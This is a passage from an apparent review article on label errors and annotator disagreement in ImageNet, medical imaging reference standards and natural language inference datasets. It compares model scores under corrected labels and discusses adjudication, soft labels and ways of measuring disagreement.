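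Part of the problem was that some categories made little sense. "Tiger cat" contains striped domestic cats, South American wild cats and tigers, although tigers have their own category. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories for the same thing. Every validation picture labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, and when the researchers renamed the category "kayak", one model's accuracy on it rose from 48% to 100%.

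An expert relabelled four categories from the weasel family and found that the original label was right for 68% of the images labelled mink, 44% of those labelled weasel, 32% of those labelled polecat and 2% of those labelled black-footed ferret. Only one picture in the last category showed a black-footed ferret, and most of the rest showed domestic ferrets. The group also found 797 validation images that appear in the training set under a different label, so a model that had memorised every training label would get them wrong.

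### ReImageNet

In August 2026 the same group, based in Prague, published ReImageNet, a relabelling of the whole validation set from scratch. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe training seven annotators, aged between 16 and 50 and mostly without specialist knowledge of the categories. The researchers sorted the 1,000 categories into 97 related groups, with a median of seven categories per group, so that nobody had to think about all of them at once.

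Before labelling a category, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a definition to fit them. "Ear", for example, officially means a spike of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show maize. The software then suggested boxes around up to five objects in each image, along with 20 possible labels and example pictures for each. Annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions. Unlike the Serengeti volunteers, they had a "Not sure" button, which marked an object for a second phase of checking.

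About 12% of the original labels were wrong. This includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories and the 8% that show at least one listed object, but not the one the label names. A third of the images (33.3%) have more than one label, compared with 15% in ReaL.

The new labels raised some models' scores much more than others'. The scores below leave out images with no listed object. With the new labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

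| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained to match images with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
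| EVA-02 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Every model scores higher when any of several correct labels is accepted for an image. The classifiers trained on ImageNet lose most of that gain because they no longer get credit for reproducing its labeling mistakes. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gives the original label for at least a third of the 4,150 images where that label is wrong but an object from another ImageNet class is present.

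More lenient scoring makes the new scores hard to compare with older ones. Volkov and colleagues therefore also made 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one labelled object, so that they could use single-label scoring again. On these crops, SigLIP2-g scores 78.9% and EVA-02 scores 77.8%, although EVA-02 scores higher on whole images.

### Rules that changed during the work

At first, the annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, such as a sock on a distant figure, and annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the context. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first view, roughly those a person would notice within five seconds. Annotators will still differ over what stands out, but they no longer have to search the background.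 Volkov and colleagues say that the high share of images with several labels partly reflects the original rule, so the 33.3% cannot be taken as the share under the new one.

The team also debated in its group chat whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. A yes or no would have lost information, so the team kept the ordinary label and added an attribute. "Rendition" marks toys, drawings and other imitations, and "reflection" marks objects seen in a mirror or in water. Three more attributes mark objects identifiable only by reading text, groups of five or more of the same thing, and objects that a viewer notices immediately.

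These attributes also allow new comparisons. On pictures with a single label, EfficientNetV2, another classifier, scores 9.8 points below its average when the object is a rendition, while GPT-5.4 scores only 2.3 points below its average. But annotators had already labelled many images before the attributes existed, so someone had to go back and add them.

### When GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators

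The group had already tested how far it could trust its annotators, using an earlier set of new labels covering 625 categories. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, sent annotators back to 2,972 images whose original labels the team had rejected. For each image, the annotators saw four unattributed answers in random order: the team's own, the original label, one from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) and one from a SigLIP model.

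GPT-4o had disagreed with the team on about half of these images. When the team had given one of these disputed images a single label, annotators now accepted GPT-4o's answer in 52.6% of cases, either alone or alongside the team's. They kept the team's label without adding GPT-4o's in 30.9% and rejected both in the remaining 16.5%. For disputed images with several labels, they accepted GPT-4o's answer in 49.5% of cases. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* treats the cases in which annotators did not accept GPT-4o's answer as ones where the team had been right, which overlooks the 16.5% of single-label cases in which annotators rejected the team's label too.

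These images were unusually difficult, so GPT-4o would not be right in half of all disagreements. The bigger problem is that suggestions can steer annotators. Hiding the source stops them from deferring to a model they trust, but someone who is unsure may still accept a plausible label. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Measuring it would require having a second group review the same images without suggestions, or mixing a few deliberately wrong suggestions in with the real ones.

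The risk matters more in ReImageNet's second phase, where annotators see suggestions from multimodal language models, the type whose scores rise most under the new labels. But their suggestions probably don't explain most of the rise, because the 625-category labels, which predate that phase, had already raised such models' scores by 6 to 11 points.

### Errors in datasets built from ImageNet

Many other test sets build on ImageNet and share its problems. Some reuse its pictures and labels, as ImageNet-C does by adding distortions to the original images, so corrected labels can largely be copied to them. Others, such as ImageNetV2, collect new pictures for the old categories. These need their own relabelling because they keep ImageNet's overlapping categories and single label per picture. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset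 Quality Enhancement*, had 15 annotators relabel ImageNetV2's 10,000 images with the help of a model's suggestions. They found at least two labels for 47.88% of the images and none for 1.29%.

Volkov and colleagues estimated errors in six derived datasets without relabelling them. They took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by the new labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the dataset's label 11.15% of the time. They attributed the difference of 6.41 percentage points to wrong labels in ImageNetV2, on about 436 of 6,801 images. The same calculation gives 2,861 wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings.

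They call these figures lower bounds, but the figures are lower bounds only if the two models are as reliable on the derived dataset as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for sketches, since both models did worse on renditions in the group's own results. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is more convincing, because its photographs were collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

### Whether one pass could be enough

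Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can realistically finish annotation on this scale in one pass, because some errors and gaps in the definitions become apparent only during labelling. Their experience is good evidence for this. Before they started, they had published a detailed study of ImageNet's flaws and expected it to be enough to write reliable guidelines. It was not enough, even with trained annotators who could ask questions at any time.

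But this was one team working with 1,000 inherited categories, and it preferred redefining a category to discarding its pictures. A team that chose its own categories could avoid pairs like "laptop" and "notebook" from the start. By first piloting a few pictures from every category, the team might also have found the questions about toys, mirrors and tiny objects before the main work began. A pilot would probably have missed the rarer problems, such as two nearly identical snake species, which the team told apart by tracing a photograph to the biologist who took it.

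The "forever" in the title is harder to defend. The second phase is still under way, and the team expects it to bring only minor changes. If each pass changes far fewer labels than the one before, a project can reasonably stop once the remaining errors are too few to affect the comparisons that matter. The best models in the table are less than one point apart on the new labels, so ImageNet would need a very low error rate to rank them reliably.

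## Medical images: when specialists disagree about the diagnosis

Most of ImageNet's labelling problems came from its categories and from annotators who weren't experts. But specialists with years of training also disagree about medical images. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is a well-studied example. Clinics screen people with diabetes by photographing the retina, and specialists grade each photograph as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. Patients graded moderate or worse need closer follow-up than a yearly check, so the boundary between mild and moderate matters most.

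### A vote among eight ophthalmologists

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google (2016) trained the model in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* on 128,175 retinal photographs. Each photograph had three to seven grades from a pool of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. For the larger of two test sets, eight ophthalmologists graded 9,963 photographs without seeing each other's grades. A photograph counted as "referable" if at least half of them saw moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina.

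The team had picked the graders who were most consistent when grading the same photograph twice. Even so, all eight agreed on only 19.6% of the referable photographs, compared with 85.6% of the non-referable ones. The model's AUC was 0.991, meaning it scored a random referable photograph higher than a random non-referable one 99.1% of the time. But this measures how well the model reproduces the graders' vote. Gulshan and colleagues warn that the model may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. The test can't reveal this weakness, because the majority would have labelled photographs with such signs healthy.

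The team also tested where extra grades are most useful. More grades per training photograph did not improve the model, but extra grades did help in the tuning set, which developers use to compare versions of a model. When the team kept the model fixed and cut the grades behind each tuning label from an average of 4.5 to one, the model's measured performance fell by 36%, only because the labels were less reliable.

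### Adjudication by retina specialists

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, replaced the vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 new photographs, then discussed each one they had graded differently until all three agreed. Of the 1,958 photographs, 1,813 were clear enough to grade fully.

Discussion raised the grade of 97 photographs and lowered that of 16, compared with a majority vote of the same three specialists. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. By majority vote, they had missed 25 of these (11.9%), grading 22 of the 25 as having no retinopathy at all. Individually, they had missed between 18% and 26%. The weighted kappa between the vote and the final grades was 0.91, a very high agreement score, even though the vote missed about one in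 eight of the most important cases.

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade. In 69 cases, the main reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is often the first sign of the disease. In 39, it was an artefact such as a speck of dust on the lens, which can look like a microaneurysm. In another 30, it was confusion over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. The same speck can appear in many photographs, and several graders can misread it in the same way, so a majority vote often doesn't correct the mistake.

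During discussion, the specialists also agreed on more precise definitions, because the official ones left some cases open, such as how to grade a photograph with many haemorrhages. They said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. The adjudicated labels are therefore stricter than the diagnosis a patient would probably get in an ordinary clinic.

The new labels changed the measured accuracy of models. For moderate or worse disease, a reconstruction of the 2016 model had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' vote and 0.942 against their adjudicated grades. The adjudicated labels also made an improvement easier to detect. The model's original input images were so small that a microaneurysm could be less than one pixel wide. When the researchers gave the model larger images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose by less than one percentage point against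 the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. A team relying on votes might have concluded that larger images weren't worth the extra computation.

Krause and colleagues also used adjudicated grades for their tuning set of 3,737 photographs, which was 0.22% the size of the training set. The final model reached an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, and they present the small adjudicated set as an inexpensive way to improve a model. That is plausible, but the final model also used larger images, a newer design and far more training data. They did not train an otherwise identical model with a tuning set labelled by vote, so it is not known how much the adjudicated set contributed.

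### Whether a second panel would agree

Two panels may each reach consensus through discussion and still disagree with each other. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues tested this on 1,100 chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). Two separate panels, each of three radiologists, labelled every image for six findings. Each panel then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing, so that a senior colleague could not dominate. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two single readers and between the two panels. Under the "any reader" rule, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reported it.

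| Finding | Single readers | Panel vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

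The best method depended on why readers disagreed. Fractures are easy to miss, but once one radiologist pointed one out, the others nearly always agreed, so the "any reader" rule worked as well as discussion and took less time. With oedema, the readers saw the same faint shading but disagreed over how much shading counts as oedema. Discussion helped most here, though agreement remained low. For nodules, discussion slightly reduced agreement between the panels, because one panel more often settled on "possible".

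Panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds of discussion. But for one X-ray with a suspected pneumothorax, one panel decided it was present and the other decided it was absent. Unanimity after discussion is therefore weak evidence that a label is right unless a separate panel reaches the same conclusion.

### Labels taken from written reports

Adjudication is too slow for very large datasets. For two widely used collections of chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 (more than 100,000 images) and CheXpert (more than 200,000), software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had written while treating patients. Researchers still take labels from reports to test commercial products. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* used language models and text-matching rules to extract them. In *Retrospective comparison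 of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of bleeding in the brain, three radiologists sorted the reports into positive and negative without looking at the scans at that stage.

Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's questions, such as whether a feeding tube is in the right place or whether yesterday's pneumonia has improved, rather than to list everything the image shows. They may leave out an old rib fracture, and software that treats unmentioned findings as absent will then label the image "no fracture". Phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" are also hard to convert into a yes or no, so CheXpert has a separate label for uncertainty. A radiologist who knows the patient's symptoms may also report pneumonia on the basis of a shadow that would mean little to someone with only the image.

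Even perfect extraction would usually reproduce one reader's opinion, and the single readers in the table agreed poorly on nodules and oedema. However, those readers had only the image. A report informed by the patient's history might be more accurate about the patient's condition but less accurate about what is visible in the image.

### From one reader to the patient's later health

For most diseases, no single test is always right, as Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Researchers therefore choose from several imperfect reference standards, the medical term for whatever they treat as the correct answer. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

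| Reference standard | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | One reading per image | The reader's habits and oversights |
| Panel vote | Several readings | Signs that most readers miss |
| Adjudicated panel | Several readings and discussion | Shared training, persuasive members |
| Second test, such as a CT scan or biopsy | Another procedure, sometimes invasive | Only some patients have it |
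| Later outcome | Months or years of follow-up | Disease may begin after the image |

Expert panels are usually small. In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies. The median panel had three experts, and 13% of the studies didn't report panel size.

A second test adds evidence that the image lacks, but it can also change the task. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans to check an AI system that reads chest X-rays. CT reveals small nodules that no one could find on an X-ray, and counting these as misses would penalise the system unfairly. The researchers therefore counted an abnormality only if CT confirmed it and radiologists could also see it on the X-ray. This tests X-ray reading more fairly,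 but the standard again depends on readers' judgement.

The study also included only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan. This can cause verification bias. Suppose 100 patients have a lung tumour and a model finds the 60 most obvious ones on X-rays. If doctors order CT for 90% of patients with obvious tumours and 10% of the rest, CT will confirm 54 tumours that the model found and only four that it missed. The model's sensitivity, the share of tumours it finds, will appear to be 93% instead of 60%.

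A biopsy also needs someone to interpret it. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status*, pathologists scoring HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment, agreed on 28.8% of samples in one study and 94.2% in another.

Later outcomes depend less on anyone's reading of the original image, but researchers must decide how long to wait. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compares radiologists with an AI system using follow-up of 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. A short period favours the radiologists, because their suspicions lead to the tests that find cancer, while a cancer that only the AI flagged may not be diagnosed until later. A long period includes more of the missed cancers, but also tumours that didn't exist when the image was taken.

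Cost often limits how many scans specialists can review. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a study of blood clots in the lungs, radiologists rechecked only 200 of 5,042 scans because of staff shortages and a lack of funding. These were all 93 scans that the software had flagged and 107 chosen at random from the rest. For the full results, the researchers assumed that none of the unreviewed negative scans showed a clot. If the radiologists had found one missed clot among the 107, the best estimate for all 4,949 negative scans would have been about 46 missed clots, but the researchers' assumption would have put the total at one.

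### The same answers scored twice

A product's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on the reference standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, describes two evaluations of one company's software for finding inflammation at the roots of teeth. The software's sensitivity was 92.3% when the standard was two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when it was a type of CT. The two evaluations also used different patients and designs, so the standard may explain only part of the gap.

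Scoring the same answers against two standards removes that problem. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against labels from a public repository, which had also supplied the assistant's training labels. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to label the images. This panel considered 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against the panel's labels was 78.4% without the assistant and 80.8% with it. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in two secondary ones.

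Most of this change came from leaving out the borderline images. On the remaining 27, there was no significant benefit even when answers were scored against the repository's labels. The apparent benefit was concentrated in the 23 borderline cases, where the assistant had moved students towards the repository's answers. It is hard to call that an improvement in diagnosis when the panel couldn't agree on a diagnosis for those images. But the panel's labels weren't clearly better than the repository's, since its members agreed little before discussion (Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale). The experiment shows that the conclusion depends on which labels are used as the standard, but it doesn't establish which are right.

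Average agreement can also stay the same while individual labels change. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) compared one AI system's output with the labels of five readers who had examined breast tissue with and without suggestions from other software. The system agreed with the readers about 55% of the time in both conditions, but 20% of individual readings switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it. Estimates of how often it would agree with a new reader ranged from 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions.

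Olayinka cites professional guidance that recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" when labels are uncertain. The guidance also recommends reporting the annotators' qualifications, how much they disagreed and which labels are missing. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, provides software for analysing studies with several readers. Such an analysis estimates how much a result might change with different readers and patients, but it can't show whether the reference labels are right.

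### Checking a benchmark with little of doctors' time

Doctors' time also limits the labelling of medical text. MedCalc-Bench is a benchmark of about 11,000 tasks in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as one for the severity of pneumonia. MedCalc-Bench used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from the notes and used scripts to calculate the answers. Most of these tasks have one correct number, unlike the open-ended medical advice discussed in a later section.

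Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test labels in three stages:

1. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, examined each label and how it had been produced. At least four runs flagged the same label as wrong in 279 cases (26.6%). A doctor checked seven of these and agreed with every flag.
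2. Five new runs calculated each answer without seeing the original label. They agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 tasks. For 286 of these, the new label either differed from the original by more than 5% or stated that the notes didn't allow an answer.
3. Three doctors divided up 50 of the tasks with the largest disagreements and worked out the answers without seeing either label. The new labels matched the doctors' answers in 37 cases and the originals in 10.

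The errors were of three kinds. Some came from misread notes, as when GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. Others came from faulty scripts, one of which counted part of a coma score twice. The rest came from questions with no valid answer, such as one about correcting for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

These results are good evidence that many original labels were wrong, but weaker evidence that the new ones are right. Only one doctor answered each of the 50 tasks, and the new label still differed from the doctor's answer in 13. Five runs of the same model can also all make the same mistake.

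The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding answers that matched a label. One copy trained on the original labels and the other on the new ones, with all else equal. On the 50 tasks the doctors had answered, the model's agreement with them rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and to 51.9% with the new ones. The gap would be smaller on typical tasks, because these 50 were chosen for their large disagreements. On all 887 tasks, the scores were 62.6% and 71.4%, but most of the labels in that test came from the same process as the second model's training labels, which probably gave it an advantage.

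## Sentence inference: disagreement that more annotators do not remove

No later test will settle a disagreement about what a sentence implies, whereas a biopsy can sometimes settle one about an X-ray. Researchers have studied such disagreements closely in natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads two sentences, assumes that the first is true, and decides whether the second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI, a widely used dataset, takes its first sentences from photo captions, while MNLI takes them from letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other sources. Each pair in their test sets has labels from five annotators, and the majority label counts as correct.

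In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes someone at sunrise who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". The second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the original annotators answered "follows" and two answered "neither". When researchers later asked 100 more people, 50 chose each answer. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, but both answers are easy to defend. A parachute is meant to bring people down safely, so someone gliding under one is falling to safety. But the person may be paragliding for fun, with no danger to escape.

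### One peak or two

If annotators disagree only because they make random mistakes, their answers should cluster around one true value. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. For each pair, 50 people on Mechanical Turk moved a slider between −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) and 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters and adjusting for differences in how people used the slider, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

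For every pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which can be wide for a hard pair but has only one peak. The other could combine several bell curves. They then compared how probable each model made the ten held-out ratings, since an unnecessary extra peak would usually predict new ratings worse. One curve was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one pair with two peaks, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether what someone confesses must be true.

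A second peak in the ratings is evidence that the split would recur with new raters. It doesn't show that both groups are right, since people can make the same mistake.

Raters may also disagree because isolated sentences leave out details, which each reader fills in differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new items from Wikipedia and showed raters either two words, two sentences or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could account for some of the increase.

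Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five people judge the second sentence of each of 225 SNLI pairs, first against the caption and later against the photograph it described. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The annotators were also fairly sure of their answers about the photographs, with an average confidence of 5.4 on a six-point scale when all five agreed and 4.8 when they split three to two. The original label of every pair was "neither", so pairs with other labels might behave differently.

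### A hundred labels per pair

The 100 votes on the parachute pair come from ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal built to measure such splits precisely (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). They collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had supported the majority label. To check the annotators' work without penalizing the disagreement they wanted to measure, they mixed in pairs that almost everyone answers the same way and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of those right.

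The new majority differed from the original label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The researchers had picked pairs with low agreement, so these changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full sets. In one pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones in the first sentence and listening to music in the second. Three of the first five annotators answered "follows", but 93 of the next 100 answered "neither".

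More annotators make the estimate of a split in opinion more accurate, but they don't make the split smaller. If 60% of people would answer "follows" and 40% "neither", a group of five will have a majority for "neither" 32% of the time. With 100 people, the chance drops to about 2%, but the vote will still be close to 60–40. When Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each dataset, the votes were very similar to the first group's.

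The language models of the time matched the majority label on about 90% of the pairs annotators agreed on most and about 50% of those they agreed on least. When annotators split evenly on a pair, matching the majority is mostly luck, so Nie and colleagues question whether improving accuracy on such pairs is worthwhile. The models' probabilities also matched the human votes poorly. On the MNLI pairs, no model's probabilities were closer to the votes than a guess of one third for each label.

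### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate reasonable minority readings from mistakes by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs. They could give a pair more than one label, with a reason for each. In a second round, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who wrote them. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approved their own reason for it in this round. Chew and colleagues later tested their framework on the resulting dataset, VariErr.

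In one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. Between them, the annotators gave this pair all three labels.

| Label | Reason | Judgement in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Follows (one annotator) | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | All four rejected it, including its author |
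| Neither (two annotators) | The text gives only the lowest price | All four accepted it |
| Contradicts (one annotator) | The text has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Its author and one colleague rejected it, and two colleagues accepted it |

Only the label "neither" survived. The annotators gave 878 labels across the 500 pairs, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. The error rate was 25% for "contradicts", 20% for "follows" and 6% for "neither". The paper also describes 188 of the 500 pairs as "self-identified as errors", but this figure probably counts pairs for which an annotator rejected one of their own reasons, even if the label survived.

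The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, and Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.35 to 0.50. By this test, mistakes explain some of the disagreement, but much of it is label variation. However, the test depends on annotators' willingness to change their minds, since one may drop a defensible answer after reading a colleague's argument while another keeps a wrong one. If a label instead needed approval from at least two of its author's three colleagues, 27% of the labels would count as errors and alpha would be 0.69.

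Software was poor at finding the errors. Among the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious, the best method based on a model's predictions during training found 24 real errors, compared with about 15 for a random choice. GPT-4, which was also given the annotators' reasons, found 46. Ranking labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them found 35, while ranking them by the votes of the four trained annotators found 42. That comparison favours the trained annotators, because their own later judgments determine which labels count as errors.

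Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation for a different task in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*. Annotators decide how two neighbouring pieces of text are related, for example as cause or contrast, by choosing a phrase to connect them. The researchers examined 300 labels that three crowd workers had given to the same 100 passages.

| Outcome or cause of disagreement | Share of labels |
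|---|---|
| Matched at least one other worker's label | 35% |
| Ambiguous passage | 31% |
| Missed cues or complex sentences | 15% |
| Label error | 11% |
| Task design | 8% |

In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window while heavy rain falls. A worker who read this as him opening it despite the rain chose a different label from one who read the two events as simultaneous. Task design was the problem in another passage, where a conditional relation made sense but the phrase representing it, "in that case", sounded unnatural. The researchers decided which labels were errors without asking the workers, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 14.7% in VariErr.

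### Several truths or a badly worded question

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had already taken disagreement between annotators as a reason to reject the idea of a single correct truth. They call that idea "antiquated" and blame it for most of the seven myths about annotation they describe. Outside mathematics, they argue, truth is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. Their alternative, "crowd truth", uses many people's labels for the same sentence to represent the range of reasonable interpretations. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which develops the method, adds that most projects never record this range because they have too few annotators or use majority votes.

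Collecting more labels and keeping them is good advice, but the theory goes too far, because whether an antelope in a photograph is an impala doesn't depend on how 25 volunteers voted. Crowds also make mistakes, so the range of their answers can be wider than the range of reasonable ones.

In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) takes a more moderate position and accepts a single ground truth for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. But if someone answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", an annotator could reasonably label the reply as a yes or a no. Plank prefers "human label variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the two answers can't both be right. Plank still counts slips of attention as errors, and urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for part of a dataset.

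The main objection is that labels often vary for reasons other than an item having several valid answers. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two annotators with identical views who were this inconsistent would also disagree with each other on about a quarter of items. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study in which untrained people did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's writing from human writing. Each text was written by either GPT-3 or a person, so the variation in labels did not reflect several valid answers.

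Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists underspecified guidelines among the main sources of disagreement in this task. Under a common definition from 2006, the second sentence follows from the first if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true". In formal logic, it follows only if it is true in every situation in which the first is true, so the answer for the parachute pair is "neither". The choice of standard may also explain the change in the headphones pair, because ChaosNLI's annotators had to judge whether the statement was "definitely correct", and headphones make music likely but not certain.

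Discussion might also remove some disagreement. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studies phrases such as "began the book", where readers must infer what the person began to do. It attributes disagreement to the difficulty of imagining other scenarios and suggests that annotators could reach a consensus by sharing the ones they had in mind.

A stricter rule would not settle whether swatting is necessarily forceful, because people understand the word differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also oppose strict rules on principle, since they want models to learn the inferences people make in everyday life. That is a good reason to give annotators loose guidelines when the model is meant for ordinary conversation, but the logician's question would probably be more useful for a model that checks contracts.

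### Training on soft labels

Majority voting gives the parachute pair the same label as a pair on which everyone answers "follows". A soft label keeps the proportions. Training then usually minimises the cross-entropy between the annotators' answers and the model's:

L = −Σ p_i log q_i

p_i is the share of annotators who chose label i, and q_i is the probability the model gives that label. With a single label, one p_i is 1 and the others are 0, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' proportions. The table compares two predictions for the parachute pair, using natural logarithms.

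| Prediction (follows, neither, contradicts) | Loss with the single label "follows" | Loss with the soft label (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Manhattan distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The confident prediction scores better against the single label, while the soft label favors the prediction closer to the votes. The last column gives the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual proportions.

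A team can get the same effect by treating each annotator's answer as a separate training example. If every item has the same number of labels, the average loss over those examples equals the soft-label loss. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which these two simple methods outperformed more complex ones.

Soft labels can bring only small gains in accuracy. With 17 possible relations between passages, Yung and colleagues' soft-label model matched the majority label 47% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on majority labels. Its predicted proportions improved more clearly, with the Manhattan distance falling from 1.13 to 0.88. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, reports a larger benefit. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of implicit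 cases, compared with 60.8% for a model trained without them, although the two models also had different training objectives.

Soft labels preserve mistakes as well as variation. A soft label for the newspaper pair would give "follows" and "contradicts" 25% each, even though the annotators who chose those labels later rejected their own reasons.

### Scoring predictions of disagreement

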